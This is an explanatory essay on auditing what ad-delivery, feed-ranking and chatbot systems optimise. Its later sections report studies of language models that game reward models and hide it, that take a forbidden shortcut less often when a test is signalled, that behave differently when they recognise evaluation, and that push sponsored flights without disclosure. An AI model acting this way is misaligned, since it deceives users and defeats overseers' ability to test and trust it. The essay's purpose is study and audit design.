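Facebook once argued in court that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on ads to test whether Facebook's own choices also affected who saw them. They first ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest, so competition for viewers can skew delivery without any change in the ad.

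They then kept the target audience, budget and timing the same and varied the ad. Facebook reports viewers' gender and region but not their race, so the researchers uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of North Carolina and Black voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from their region. They advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

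Another experiment showed that the skew didn't depend on how people reacted to the pictures. Ali and colleagues made stereotypically masculine and feminine images 98% transparent, so viewers saw only a white square. Among all US users, the audience was still about 60% men for ads with the masculine images and about 45% men for ads with the feminine ones. Software must have classified the hidden images and used the result to choose the audience.

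These results reject the candidate explanation that only targeting, budget and competition determine who sees an ad. Ali and colleagues argue that competition affected all the job ads equally because they ran at the same time for the same audience. However, competition can still affect ads differently, because an ad that everyone is likelier to click on can win auctions for more expensive viewers, much as if it had a higher bid (see the last row of the table). But raising the budget fifty-fold moved the share of men by only about ten percentage points, so this effect is unlikely to explain the gap between the ads for lumber workers and cashiers.

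The study could not rule out differences in qualifications as an explanation, since lumber work and supermarket work require different skills. It also could not show how Facebook delivered other employers' ads for the same jobs.

### Same qualifications, different employers

US employment law lets employers prefer people with the qualifications a job genuinely requires, so a platform might defend a job ad's skewed audience on those grounds. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this defence by pairing similar jobs at employers or in industries with different proportions of women.

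| Job | Employer, with women's share of the workforce | Paired employer, with women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, 2% of drivers | Instacart, over 50% of drivers |
| Software engineer | Nvidia, 19% of all staff | Netflix, 35% of technical staff |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive, 17.9% in car dealerships | Reeds Jewelers, 62% in jewellery shops |

Someone qualified to deliver pizza is presumably about as qualified to deliver groceries. If ad delivery depended only on qualification, the two ads in a pair should reach the same proportion of women, which was the null hypothesis. The researchers ran both ads at once on Facebook and LinkedIn, for the same audience and with a $50 budget each. They repeated each comparison with three audiences.

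On Facebook, the proportions differed significantly in all nine trials. For drivers and engineers, the differences matched the existing workforces, with more women seeing the Instacart and Netflix ads. There is no obvious reason why an ad's general popularity would produce that pattern. If the paired jobs require the same qualifications, the result is inconsistent with "delivery follows qualification" for these ads, but it is still consistent with "delivery follows predicted clicks". Women may be more interested in working for Instacart, for example because of its hours or reputation, or Facebook may have predicted such interest from past data.

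The researchers had told Facebook to find people likely to respond, so Facebook could also say that it was only doing what the advertiser had asked. To test this, the researchers ran the ads again, this time asking Facebook to reach as many people as possible. The gaps became smaller but were still significant in at least two of three trials for each job. An advertiser's request for responses may increase the skew, but it can't be the only cause.

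On LinkedIn, by contrast, only one of nine trials was significant, and only just. One false positive in nine tests would be unsurprising, so this is little evidence of skew, but it isn't strong evidence of equal treatment either. In the trial that Imana and colleagues break down in full, women made up 49% of the Domino's ad's viewers and 54% of the Instacart ad's. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 12 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate skew.

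LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from location, and LinkedIn hid the location of 31% to 44% of the viewers in that audience. Such inferences can also be wrong, and *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024), by the same three researchers, showed that these errors make audits miss real skew. If an auditor misclassifies 10% of each group, a true gap of ten points will look like eight.

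### Colleges and race

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) used pairs of colleges to look for racial skew on Meta's platforms. Black students make up 25% of enrollment at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. They matched three for-profit colleges with public colleges that also offered online degrees and weren't very selective. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% are.

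Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white North Carolina voters. The researchers ran every comparison twice, swapping the regions from which they drew the two groups, so that a regional preference wouldn't be mistaken for a racial one. The first ads showed a campus or a logo, with no faces. The for-profit college's ad reached a higher proportion of Black users in all six comparisons, and the difference was significant in five.

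The gap between Strayer and Colorado State was 7 percentage points in one comparison and 11 points in another that used the colleges' own style of advertising, with students' faces. With these more realistic ads, the researchers found significant skew for all three pairs. They also tested three private colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. In one example, 52% of the people who saw DeVry University's ad were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's.

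The colleges are less closely matched than the jobs. Imana and colleagues accept that familiarity with a college's name or family ties to its graduates could make its ad more relevant to some users. They reduced this risk by choosing non-elite colleges outside the audience's home state. The results count against the claim that Meta delivers ads for similar opportunities to similar audiences, but Black users may still have been more likely to click on the for-profit ads. (A lawsuit alleging the same pattern survived Meta's attempt to have it dismissed, in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*.)

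### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms used characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022) but settled and paid a penalty of $115,054. Meta also had to develop the Variance Reduction System (VRS), according to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta later voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads.

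VRS compares the people who see an ad with the eligible audience, meaning the active users who fit the advertiser's targeting. It weights eligible users by how many ads they have seen in the past 30 days. For each group *g*, let *Eg* be its share of those earlier ad views and *Dg* its share of this ad's views. Then

variance = ½ × Σ |*Eg* − *Dg*|

If men account for 50% of the eligible audience's views but 40% of the ad's, the variance is 10%. VRS then adjusts Meta's bids to show the ad more often to the under-served group or less often to the other. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta must keep the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of ads by sex and 81% by race, which it estimates from surnames and zip codes.

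These targets leave large gaps. An ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as balanced between the sexes. Each ad also counts equally, whatever its size, so Meta could meet the race target while exempting the largest 19% of ads from it. In a sample of political ads, Imana, Shen and colleagues found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views.

They tested VRS by running 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, each with a budget of $20. None was about housing, because Meta can reject an unlabelled housing ad. In the 18 pairs used to measure race, the variance was always above 10% without VRS and always below 10% with it. Gender variance was usually below 5% even without VRS.

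The auditors couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads with VRS. This method is partly circular, since any system that produced consistent audiences would seem to hit its target. But the voter data supports the estimate. The estimated baseline was 42% Black, and Black people made up 43% of the uploaded voters whom Meta matched to accounts. The auditors also showed the two ads in each pair to separate audiences so that the ads wouldn't compete with each other, but competition may have differed slightly between those audiences.

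VRS changed the audience much less for job and credit ads than for housing ads. The hair-product ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without VRS and 43% to 44% with the housing label. With a job or credit label, it was still 55% to 60%. So VRS didn't treat all three categories alike, at least for this ad, though Meta hadn't promised the same targets for jobs and credit.

VRS reduced skew, but on average, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per 1,000 people reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad. The Justice Department announced that court oversight of the settlement would run until June 27, 2026.

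### Are predicted clicks a defence?

The paired-ad studies do not rule out that delivery follows predicted clicks, and Meta's own formula suggests that this is at least partly true. That does not settle whether following predicted clicks excuses the skew.

There is a reasonable case that relevance can justify skewed ad delivery. Advertisers want to reach people who will respond, and users generally prefer ads that interest them. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of albums, the audience was 80% white for the country music ad and 13% white for the hip-hop ad. They accepted that this could be relevance prediction working as intended. A platform can also predict clicks without setting out to exclude anyone, and an advertiser that asks for clicks has some responsibility for the result.

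Critics reply that missing a job ad matters more than missing an album ad. A woman who would have applied for a lumber job can't respond to an ad she never sees, and she has no easy way to find out that she missed it. Past behaviour may also reflect past discrimination. For-profit colleges have long been accused of targeting racial minorities, so if Black users now click on their ads more often, such targeting may be the reason. Imana and colleagues also point to the legal doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns unequal outcomes regardless of intent and can require the platform to justify them.

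Click prediction is a good answer to the charge that Meta deliberately excluded women or Black users. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that these users had less chance to see an opportunity, because it only explains how that happened. Delivery data can't settle whether the skew is acceptable, even if both sides agree on what caused it.

Auditors can test whether relevance explains a skewed audience. If Meta shows an ad to fewer women because they are less likely to click, the women who see it shouldn't click more often than the men. Ali and colleagues describe an earlier study of ads for science and technology careers in which women clicked more often but men saw the ads more. Higher prices for reaching women might explain this, but lower interest wouldn't. As with other outcome-based tests, the average click rate can be a poor guide to the marginal viewer's click rate. The test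 also needs far more data than a comparison of audiences. To distinguish click rates of 1% and 1.5% with 80% power, an auditor would need about 7,700 viewers in each group, whereas the ads in the VRS audit averaged about 1,500 views.

A platform's defence is also weaker if it could reduce the skew cheaply. Imana, Shen and colleagues split a $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This reached more people in every group than VRS did in the vast majority of comparisons, and at a lower cost per person, so balanced delivery doesn't require VRS's extra cost. But the experiment didn't compare split budgets with ordinary delivery or measure how many clicks an advertiser would lose. *Into the Unknown* (2026) takes up budget splitting for cases where demographic data are missing. The settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target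 by race or sex, so Meta would have to split the budgets for them.

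## What have tests of social media feeds and chatbots shown about their objectives?

Meta publishes the formula behind its ad auctions, so auditors know which quantities it combines. Claims about feeds and chatbots are usually vaguer. Companies and critics say that a feed shows users what they want, that it maximizes engagement (such as likes, replies and viewing time), or that payment doesn't affect a chatbot's answers. The last claim, like a booking site's promise to ignore fees, rules out one influence without naming the objective. Auditors can test all three claims, but only after deciding what evidence would count against each.

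That decision is hardest for "what users want". If wanting a post means clicking on it, the first claim is a version of the second. It becomes a separate candidate only if researchers measure what users want another way, such as by asking them.

### Buttons and bots on YouTube

YouTube gives viewers several buttons for rejecting videos. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested them in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), using data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. The extension added a "stop recommending" button to videos, and Mozilla randomly assigned what the button did. It sent YouTube nothing for the control group and one of YouTube's own signals, such as "not interested", for everyone else. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube kept recommending videos similar to the rejected ones.

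The "not interested" button prevented 11% of these unwanted recommendations compared with the dummy button, and "dislike" prevented 12%. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, and "don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. These results count against "the feed shows what users want", assuming that people who reject a video also want to avoid similar ones. YouTube disputed that assumption, replying that its controls aren't meant to filter out whole topics.

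Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested how the recommender affects political viewing. Their bots first watched the videos that a real user had watched. Then one bot continued with the user's actual choices while others followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real users had chosen, especially when the user watched a lot of partisan content.

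The result is evidence against the theory that YouTube raises engagement by pushing people towards extreme videos. YouTube could still be maximizing engagement, since moderate videos might hold people's attention better. If anything, the result is mild evidence against the theory that YouTube shows heavy partisan viewers what they want, since their own choices were more partisan than the recommendations.

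### Asking Twitter users

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured what users wanted by asking them. In February 2023, they used a browser extension to record the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 US users. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, shuffled the two sets together, and asked the user whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

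Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (P = 0.022). But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's (P = 0.005). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so it was better at keeping them there than at choosing political tweets they said they wanted.

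A ranker designed to show users what they say they want could still predict this poorly, because platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks to learn from. But it could always show recent tweets from followed accounts instead, so it shouldn't do systematically worse than a chronological feed. The political result is evidence against the hypothesis that the feed shows what users say they want.

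The lower average rating for political tweets isn't decisive, because averages can mislead here as they do in police searches. Suppose a chronological feed contains one political tweet that a user loves, and the algorithm adds two more that the user likes. The average rating of political tweets falls, even if the two additions are better than any other tweets available. Ratings for all tweets together avoid this problem and slightly favour the algorithm. This suggests that the algorithm served users' stated wishes a little, which is a much weaker claim than that it maximized them.

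Milli and her co-authors also re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's own answers. The new top ten contained less anger and fewer partisan tweets than the algorithm's selection, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It still contained about as much hostility towards that side. A feed could therefore pass a test of "shows what users want" and still reinforce their political views.

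### Switching X's algorithm on and off

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on X (called Twitter until July 2023) in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They paid US users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed.

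Among X users who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on a survey measure of engagement than those who stayed. About 82% of those who switched used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Among people who switched the algorithm off, engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.081).

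These results fit the hypothesis that X maximizes engagement, but they also fit many other objectives. A feed of the day's most popular posts would probably also get more engagement than a chronological one. So might a feed that maximized long-term satisfaction, or one that maximized engagement but gave a bonus to posts X's owner liked. The experiment shows only that X's feed is more engaging than a chronological one.

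Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. This difference is weaker evidence of the algorithm's objective than it seems, because earlier ranking partly determines how many likes a post gets, as it does with reviews on Amazon.

The experiment also showed that the chronological feed is an imperfect record of what users want, because the algorithm can change whom they follow. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative political activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. A comparison with the chronological feed therefore uses a baseline that partly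 reflects the algorithm's earlier influence.

### Trying other rankings

To reject the hypothesis that a feed maximizes engagement, researchers would have to find a feasible feed that produces more engagement. They can now re-rank a platform's posts themselves. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) describes a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 US presidential campaign, in which a browser extension changed how much anti-democratic and hostile partisan content people saw. Polarization increased when people saw more of this content and decreased when they saw less.

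That outcome reveals little about X's objective, but the effect on engagement could reveal more. Milli and colleagues cite a study by Piccardi and co-authors, who moved hostile posts down in Twitter feeds and found no reduction in likes and shares. This doesn't refute "maximizes engagement" either. Near a maximum, small changes to the feed barely reduce engagement, and the hostile posts might have ranked highly because of replies rather than likes.

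In a larger experiment, researchers compared three feeds over two months and about 20 million posts. One feed imitated the big platforms' engagement-based ranking, one was chronological, and one gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. According to Northwestern University (2026), the third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. This is evidence against the defence that users would miss the toxic posts. But the researchers built the engagement-based feed themselves, so the experiment can't show what any company's own ranker maximizes.

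### What the published code adds

In spring 2023, Twitter published much of its ranking code. The main ranker predicted the probability of ten kinds of reaction to a tweet, multiplied each by a weight and added the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Asking to see less of something, or blocking or muting its author, had a weight of −74. The table applies these three weights to two invented posts.

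| Prediction for one user | Post X | Post Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 10% | 2% |
| Probability of a reply | 0.1% | 1% |
| Score from likes and replies | 0.064 | 0.145 |
| Probability of a negative reaction | 0% | 0.2% |
| Score including negative reactions | 0.064 | −0.003 |

Post X ranks first if "engagement" means the total number of likes and replies, because it would get more of them. Post Y ranks first if a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, but Post X ranks first again if the ranker also accounts for negative reactions. "Maximizes engagement" can therefore describe at least three candidate objectives, and only the third resembles what Twitter published.

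The code is direct evidence of how the ranker combined its predictions, which no outside experiment could have provided. It also shows that this ranker did not work from users' survey answers alone. But other parts of the system chose which tweets to score and filtered the results. Twitter also noted that it adjusted the weights from time to time to improve the platform's metrics, so the weighted sum was a stand-in for some further goal. Outsiders can't easily confirm that X still uses the published weights.

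Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used the weight on replies to explain a mismatch between users' values and their feeds. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 US users of X about basic values such as tradition and caring, and had a language model judge which values each post expressed. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), while posts that the algorithm amplified tended to run against them (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

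This is further evidence against "shows what users want", if what users want is measured by their stated values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they disagree with, and that the algorithm then shows them more of the same. Likes and reposts matched users' values, while Democrats' replies slightly contradicted their values. But only about 65 of the 961 reactions in this part of the study (6.8%) were replies, and the explanation depends on the algorithm's 2023 weights still applying in late 2024. Epstein and colleagues accept that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally.

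A rival explanation is that X gives conservative posts a bonus. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm showed Democrats, as well as Republicans and independents, a higher share of conservative posts among political content, and they note that such effects may depend on the owner's preferences. However, earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. An outcome-based test could help separate the explanations by comparing the weighted engagement of conservative and other posts in the same position.

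### Models with a reason to favour a sponsor

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for logged-in US adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI (2026) promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Anthropic has said its chatbot Claude will stay free of ads and that advertisers won't influence its answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). The paper found no publicly documented system in which advertisers bid to place content inside a chatbot's answer.

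Researchers have shown that a chatbot's operator could easily influence its recommendations. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the model favour certain airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or one that cost only slightly more than half as much. The researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random for each trial, so a model's tendency to recommend a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

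Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Newer models have since replaced these, but the experiment also tested what the models were responding to. Wu and colleagues varied the commission rate and the customer's wealth, and fitted this equation for each model:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

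Here α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is the weight it gives to the customer's money and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. A model that maximized the company's income would have a large positive γ. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but they responded much less consistently to the commission, and for some, including Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched on, γ was negative. This is evidence against the claim that those models maximize commission, though Wu and colleagues point out that a model that already recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time can hardly recommend it more often when the commission rises.

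The simplest explanation, that the models were following a suggestion in their instructions, doesn't account for all the results. When told to consider only the customer's interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini both usually recommended the sponsored flight more often than before.

The user's wording can also greatly reduce the effect. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and looked for ways users could protect themselves. The most effective short request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average for ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. An auditor who included that request in every question could miss a sponsor's influence.

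The experiments contradict the general claim that a well-trained model will protect users from a sponsor even if its operator nudges it to favour the sponsor. They don't refute OpenAI's promise, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves. They also show why reading the answers isn't enough to detect a sponsor's influence. In a second experiment, customers asked for a particular flight and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. In about 65% of those cases, the models didn't mention the sponsorship.

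Ownership may matter as well as payment. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models associated positive words more with the company that had trained them than with its competitors. When the researchers told models that they were a different company's product, the preference reversed. This intervention is useful because it changes the apparent owner without changing the model. But the study measured word associations, and a model could have them without recommending its owner's products to shoppers.

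### Testing the promise about ChatGPT

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an outside audit of ChatGPT's ads by Emma Lurie and co-authors, who used 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads. The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, which supports OpenAI's statement about how it displays ads. However, an answer could favour an advertiser even if the ad appeared separately.

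The marketing company SE Ranking looked for a link between the ads shown with chatbot answers and the sources those answers cite. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that ChatGPT's answer cited the advertiser in 3.63% of ad placements, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. Neither figure shows that advertising influenced the answers, because both systems try to match ads to the topic, so the advertiser will sometimes be a natural source. Detecting influence would require knowing how often the answers would have cited the same company if it hadn't advertised.

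If a chatbot often recommends a brand, that isn't evidence that the company paid for it either. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek each recommended one favoured brand in a category at least 70% of the time on average. Such a preference could have come from the model's training data.

An auditor could separate these explanations by working with an advertiser, as with the hotel that agreed to raise its fee. The advertiser would switch its ChatGPT campaign on and off in randomly chosen weeks, and the auditor would record how often ChatGPT recommended the brand. If ads have no influence, the rate should be the same whether the campaign is on or off, even if the model already tends to recommend the brand. Comparing free users with subscribers who see no ads would be easier, but the two groups may be using different models.

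The auditor would need a lot of answers, because ChatGPT's recommendations vary so much. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to several chatbots three times each. When they repeated a question to ChatGPT, on average only about 18% of all the products named in the two answers appeared in both. (The true overlap is somewhat higher, because they counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.)

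Suppose ChatGPT recommends a brand in 20% of answers when the brand isn't advertising. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, the auditor would need about 1,100 independent answers with the ad campaign on and 1,100 with it off. If ads had no effect, the same number of answers would give OpenAI about an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points. Repeated answers to the same question are not fully independent, so the auditor would need more answers in practice.

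Collecting the answers through the API, OpenAI's interface for software developers, would be much easier, but finding no problem there would reveal little about the product that shows the ads. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's website and its API shared only 12% of the sites they cited for the same question, even when the requests were less than a second apart. Their audit didn't test the promise either, because it used the website without logging in, whereas OpenAI's ad test began with logged-in users.

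The auditor also has to specify which payments count. OpenAI has licensing deals with publishers that affect which sources ChatGPT can draw on. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines how ads can also reach a model through outside software it consults. Either could change an answer without breaking OpenAI's promise about its own ads.

### An objective planted on purpose

In all these tests, nobody outside the company knows the right answer, but Anthropic ran an exercise in which the organizers did. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training, by exploiting their flaws. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting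 most of the flaws, and trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

The researchers had to check that they had planted an objective and not just a collection of habits. They had left five of the flaws out of the second stage. A model with only the habits it had practised would not exploit those five, but a model with the objective of getting high scores would. The model exploited them, which is evidence that it had the objective.

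Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could inspect its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. Four teams and one model are a small sample, but the pattern fits the theory of what behaviour can reveal. Outside auditors of ChatGPT have roughly the fourth team's access and no answer key. (A deployed model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test.)

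The fourth team had to find an unknown objective, which was harder than testing a stated claim. An operator could use a planted objective as a positive control for the simpler tests. For example, it could train a copy of its chatbot to favour a secret sponsor in one answer in twenty, then see whether auditors testing for sponsor influence could tell the copy from the original.

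## What if the system behaves differently when it is tested?

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The tests took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed pattern, so the software could distinguish them from ordinary driving by signs such as a steering wheel that never turned. The cars' pollution controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from portable equipment that showed two Volkswagen models far exceeding the limit in normal driving. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

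The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they didn't apply to the road. A behavioural audit of an algorithm likewise assumes that the auditor tests the same system that users encounter. That assumption fails if the operator gives auditors different answers, if the system detects the test and behaves differently, or if the operator changes the system after the test.

### Different answers for auditors

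A company that can tell which queries come from an auditor can answer them with a different model. Asking it to explain its decisions offers little protection. In *The Bouncer Problem* (2019), Le Merrer and Trédan compare a company that gives false explanations to a bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and blames their shoes. They prove that a customer who sees only one decision and its explanation can't detect the lie.

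Suppose a bank uses age to refuse a customer a loan. It can build a second model that ignores age but also refuses the customer, and explain that model's decision instead. Such a model is easy to find, because half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore age would refuse this customer.

With further queries, an auditor can expose the bank by finding two applicants who differ only in age and get different decisions. Every model that uses age produces at least one such pair, but in the worst case the auditor would have to search every possible input to find it. Le Merrer and Trédan trained neural networks to assess credit risk from the records of 1,000 German bank customers. When they replaced four of a customer's protected characteristics with another customer's, the decision changed in 4.25% of cases. When they replaced only sex and marital status, which the data record as a single attribute,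 it changed in 0.27%. At those rates, an auditor would need about 106 and 1,700 pairs respectively for a 99% chance of finding a conflict. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to 99.9%.) The test also works only if the bank answers the auditor with the model it uses for customers.

An auditor who knows what good answers look like may be able to detect substituted ones. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that receives all the auditor's queries at once and changes just enough answers to make two groups' rates of favourable decisions equal. Public test data give no protection against this, because a company that knows what the auditor expects can always pass by choosing answers that look both fair and plausible.

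Private data give an auditor some protection against a system that behaves differently when tested. An auditor of a content-moderation system could collect posts that independent reviewers have labelled as acceptable or harmful, and count how often the system disagrees with the labels. If the operator changes the system's answers to make the groups equal, the disagreements may exceed the auditor's tolerance. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculate the chance of detecting this, assuming that all models within the tolerance are equally likely. The chance depends on the number of queries and on how large the disparity between groups in the auditor's labels is relative to the tolerance. If the labels show no disparity, the chance is zero, because making the answers fairer also brings them closer to the labels.

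In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As the researchers increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the company eventually could not hide any gap when the task was to predict whether someone was smiling, which good models rarely get wrong. On harder tasks, it could still hide part of the gap. An auditor testing the objective "maximizes relevance" would probably do worse, because people disagree about the correct ranking.

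Comparing the auditor's answers with what users receive is more promising. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who has only one interface, controlled by the company, can't detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness standard. The paper then simulates a company whose model predicts high incomes for women only 24% as often as for men. On the audit interface, the company changes 32% of women's negative predictions to positive ones, which is enough to meet an 80% standard.

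The auditor checks some of these answers against the ordinary user interface, guessing gender from first names with 94.2% accuracy. With 127 such checks in a budget of 750 queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time. The method works only if the company does not recognize the auditor on the user interface. The auditor must also measure the error rate of the name-matching independently, because a company that supplied this figure could exaggerate it to make manipulation look like noise.

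The road tests of Volkswagen's cars worked on the same principle, as did a comparison during the 2024 European Parliament elections that found significant discrepancies between TikTok's interface for researchers and its public one. These discrepancies are good evidence that the data are unreliable, but weak evidence that the company meant to deceive anyone, because a technical fault can also cause them.

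### Changes after the audit

A company can also answer an audit honestly and then replace the model. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues assume that the new model must repeat the old answers to the auditor's queries, because the auditor could send them again, but that the company may change everything else. They prove that if the company's type of model can fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing queries protects against this better than choosing them at random.

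An auditor might check 1,000 of a million possible job applications and find equal treatment. A sufficiently flexible model could keep those 1,000 answers and discriminate in the other 999,000. A random sample would give a sound estimate of how the system behaved during the audit, but it wouldn't guarantee that the system behaves the same way the following week. Repeating the audit helps only if the auditor sends new queries.

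Companies also change their systems for ordinary reasons. Amazon's own brands dropped about ten positions in its search results in October 2023, so an audit from September would have been out of date within weeks. A finding that the evidence does not reject a candidate objective therefore needs a date and, where possible, a model version. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) call for continuous or adaptive audits for this reason.

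### Language models that recognize tests

A language model may recognize a test even if its operator is honest and changes nothing. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In one test before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

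Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that test recognition also rose in Chinese models, going from almost nothing to near the level of American models within months.

Several experiments suggest that a model can behave differently when it considers that it might be in a test, though it does not always do so. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, removing remarks about being in a test from models' written reasoning increased covert actions such as lying, and adding such remarks reduced them, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. The researchers had also trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, after which the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges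 that such results may have been affected by models becoming better at recognising tests.

A small, tentative experiment found a similar effect in a newer model. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. For its predecessor, the figures were 57% and 53%.

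Models can also behave worse in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety evaluation, which tested whether they respected warnings, and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluation, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned a possible test in 57% to 84% of evaluation runs and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

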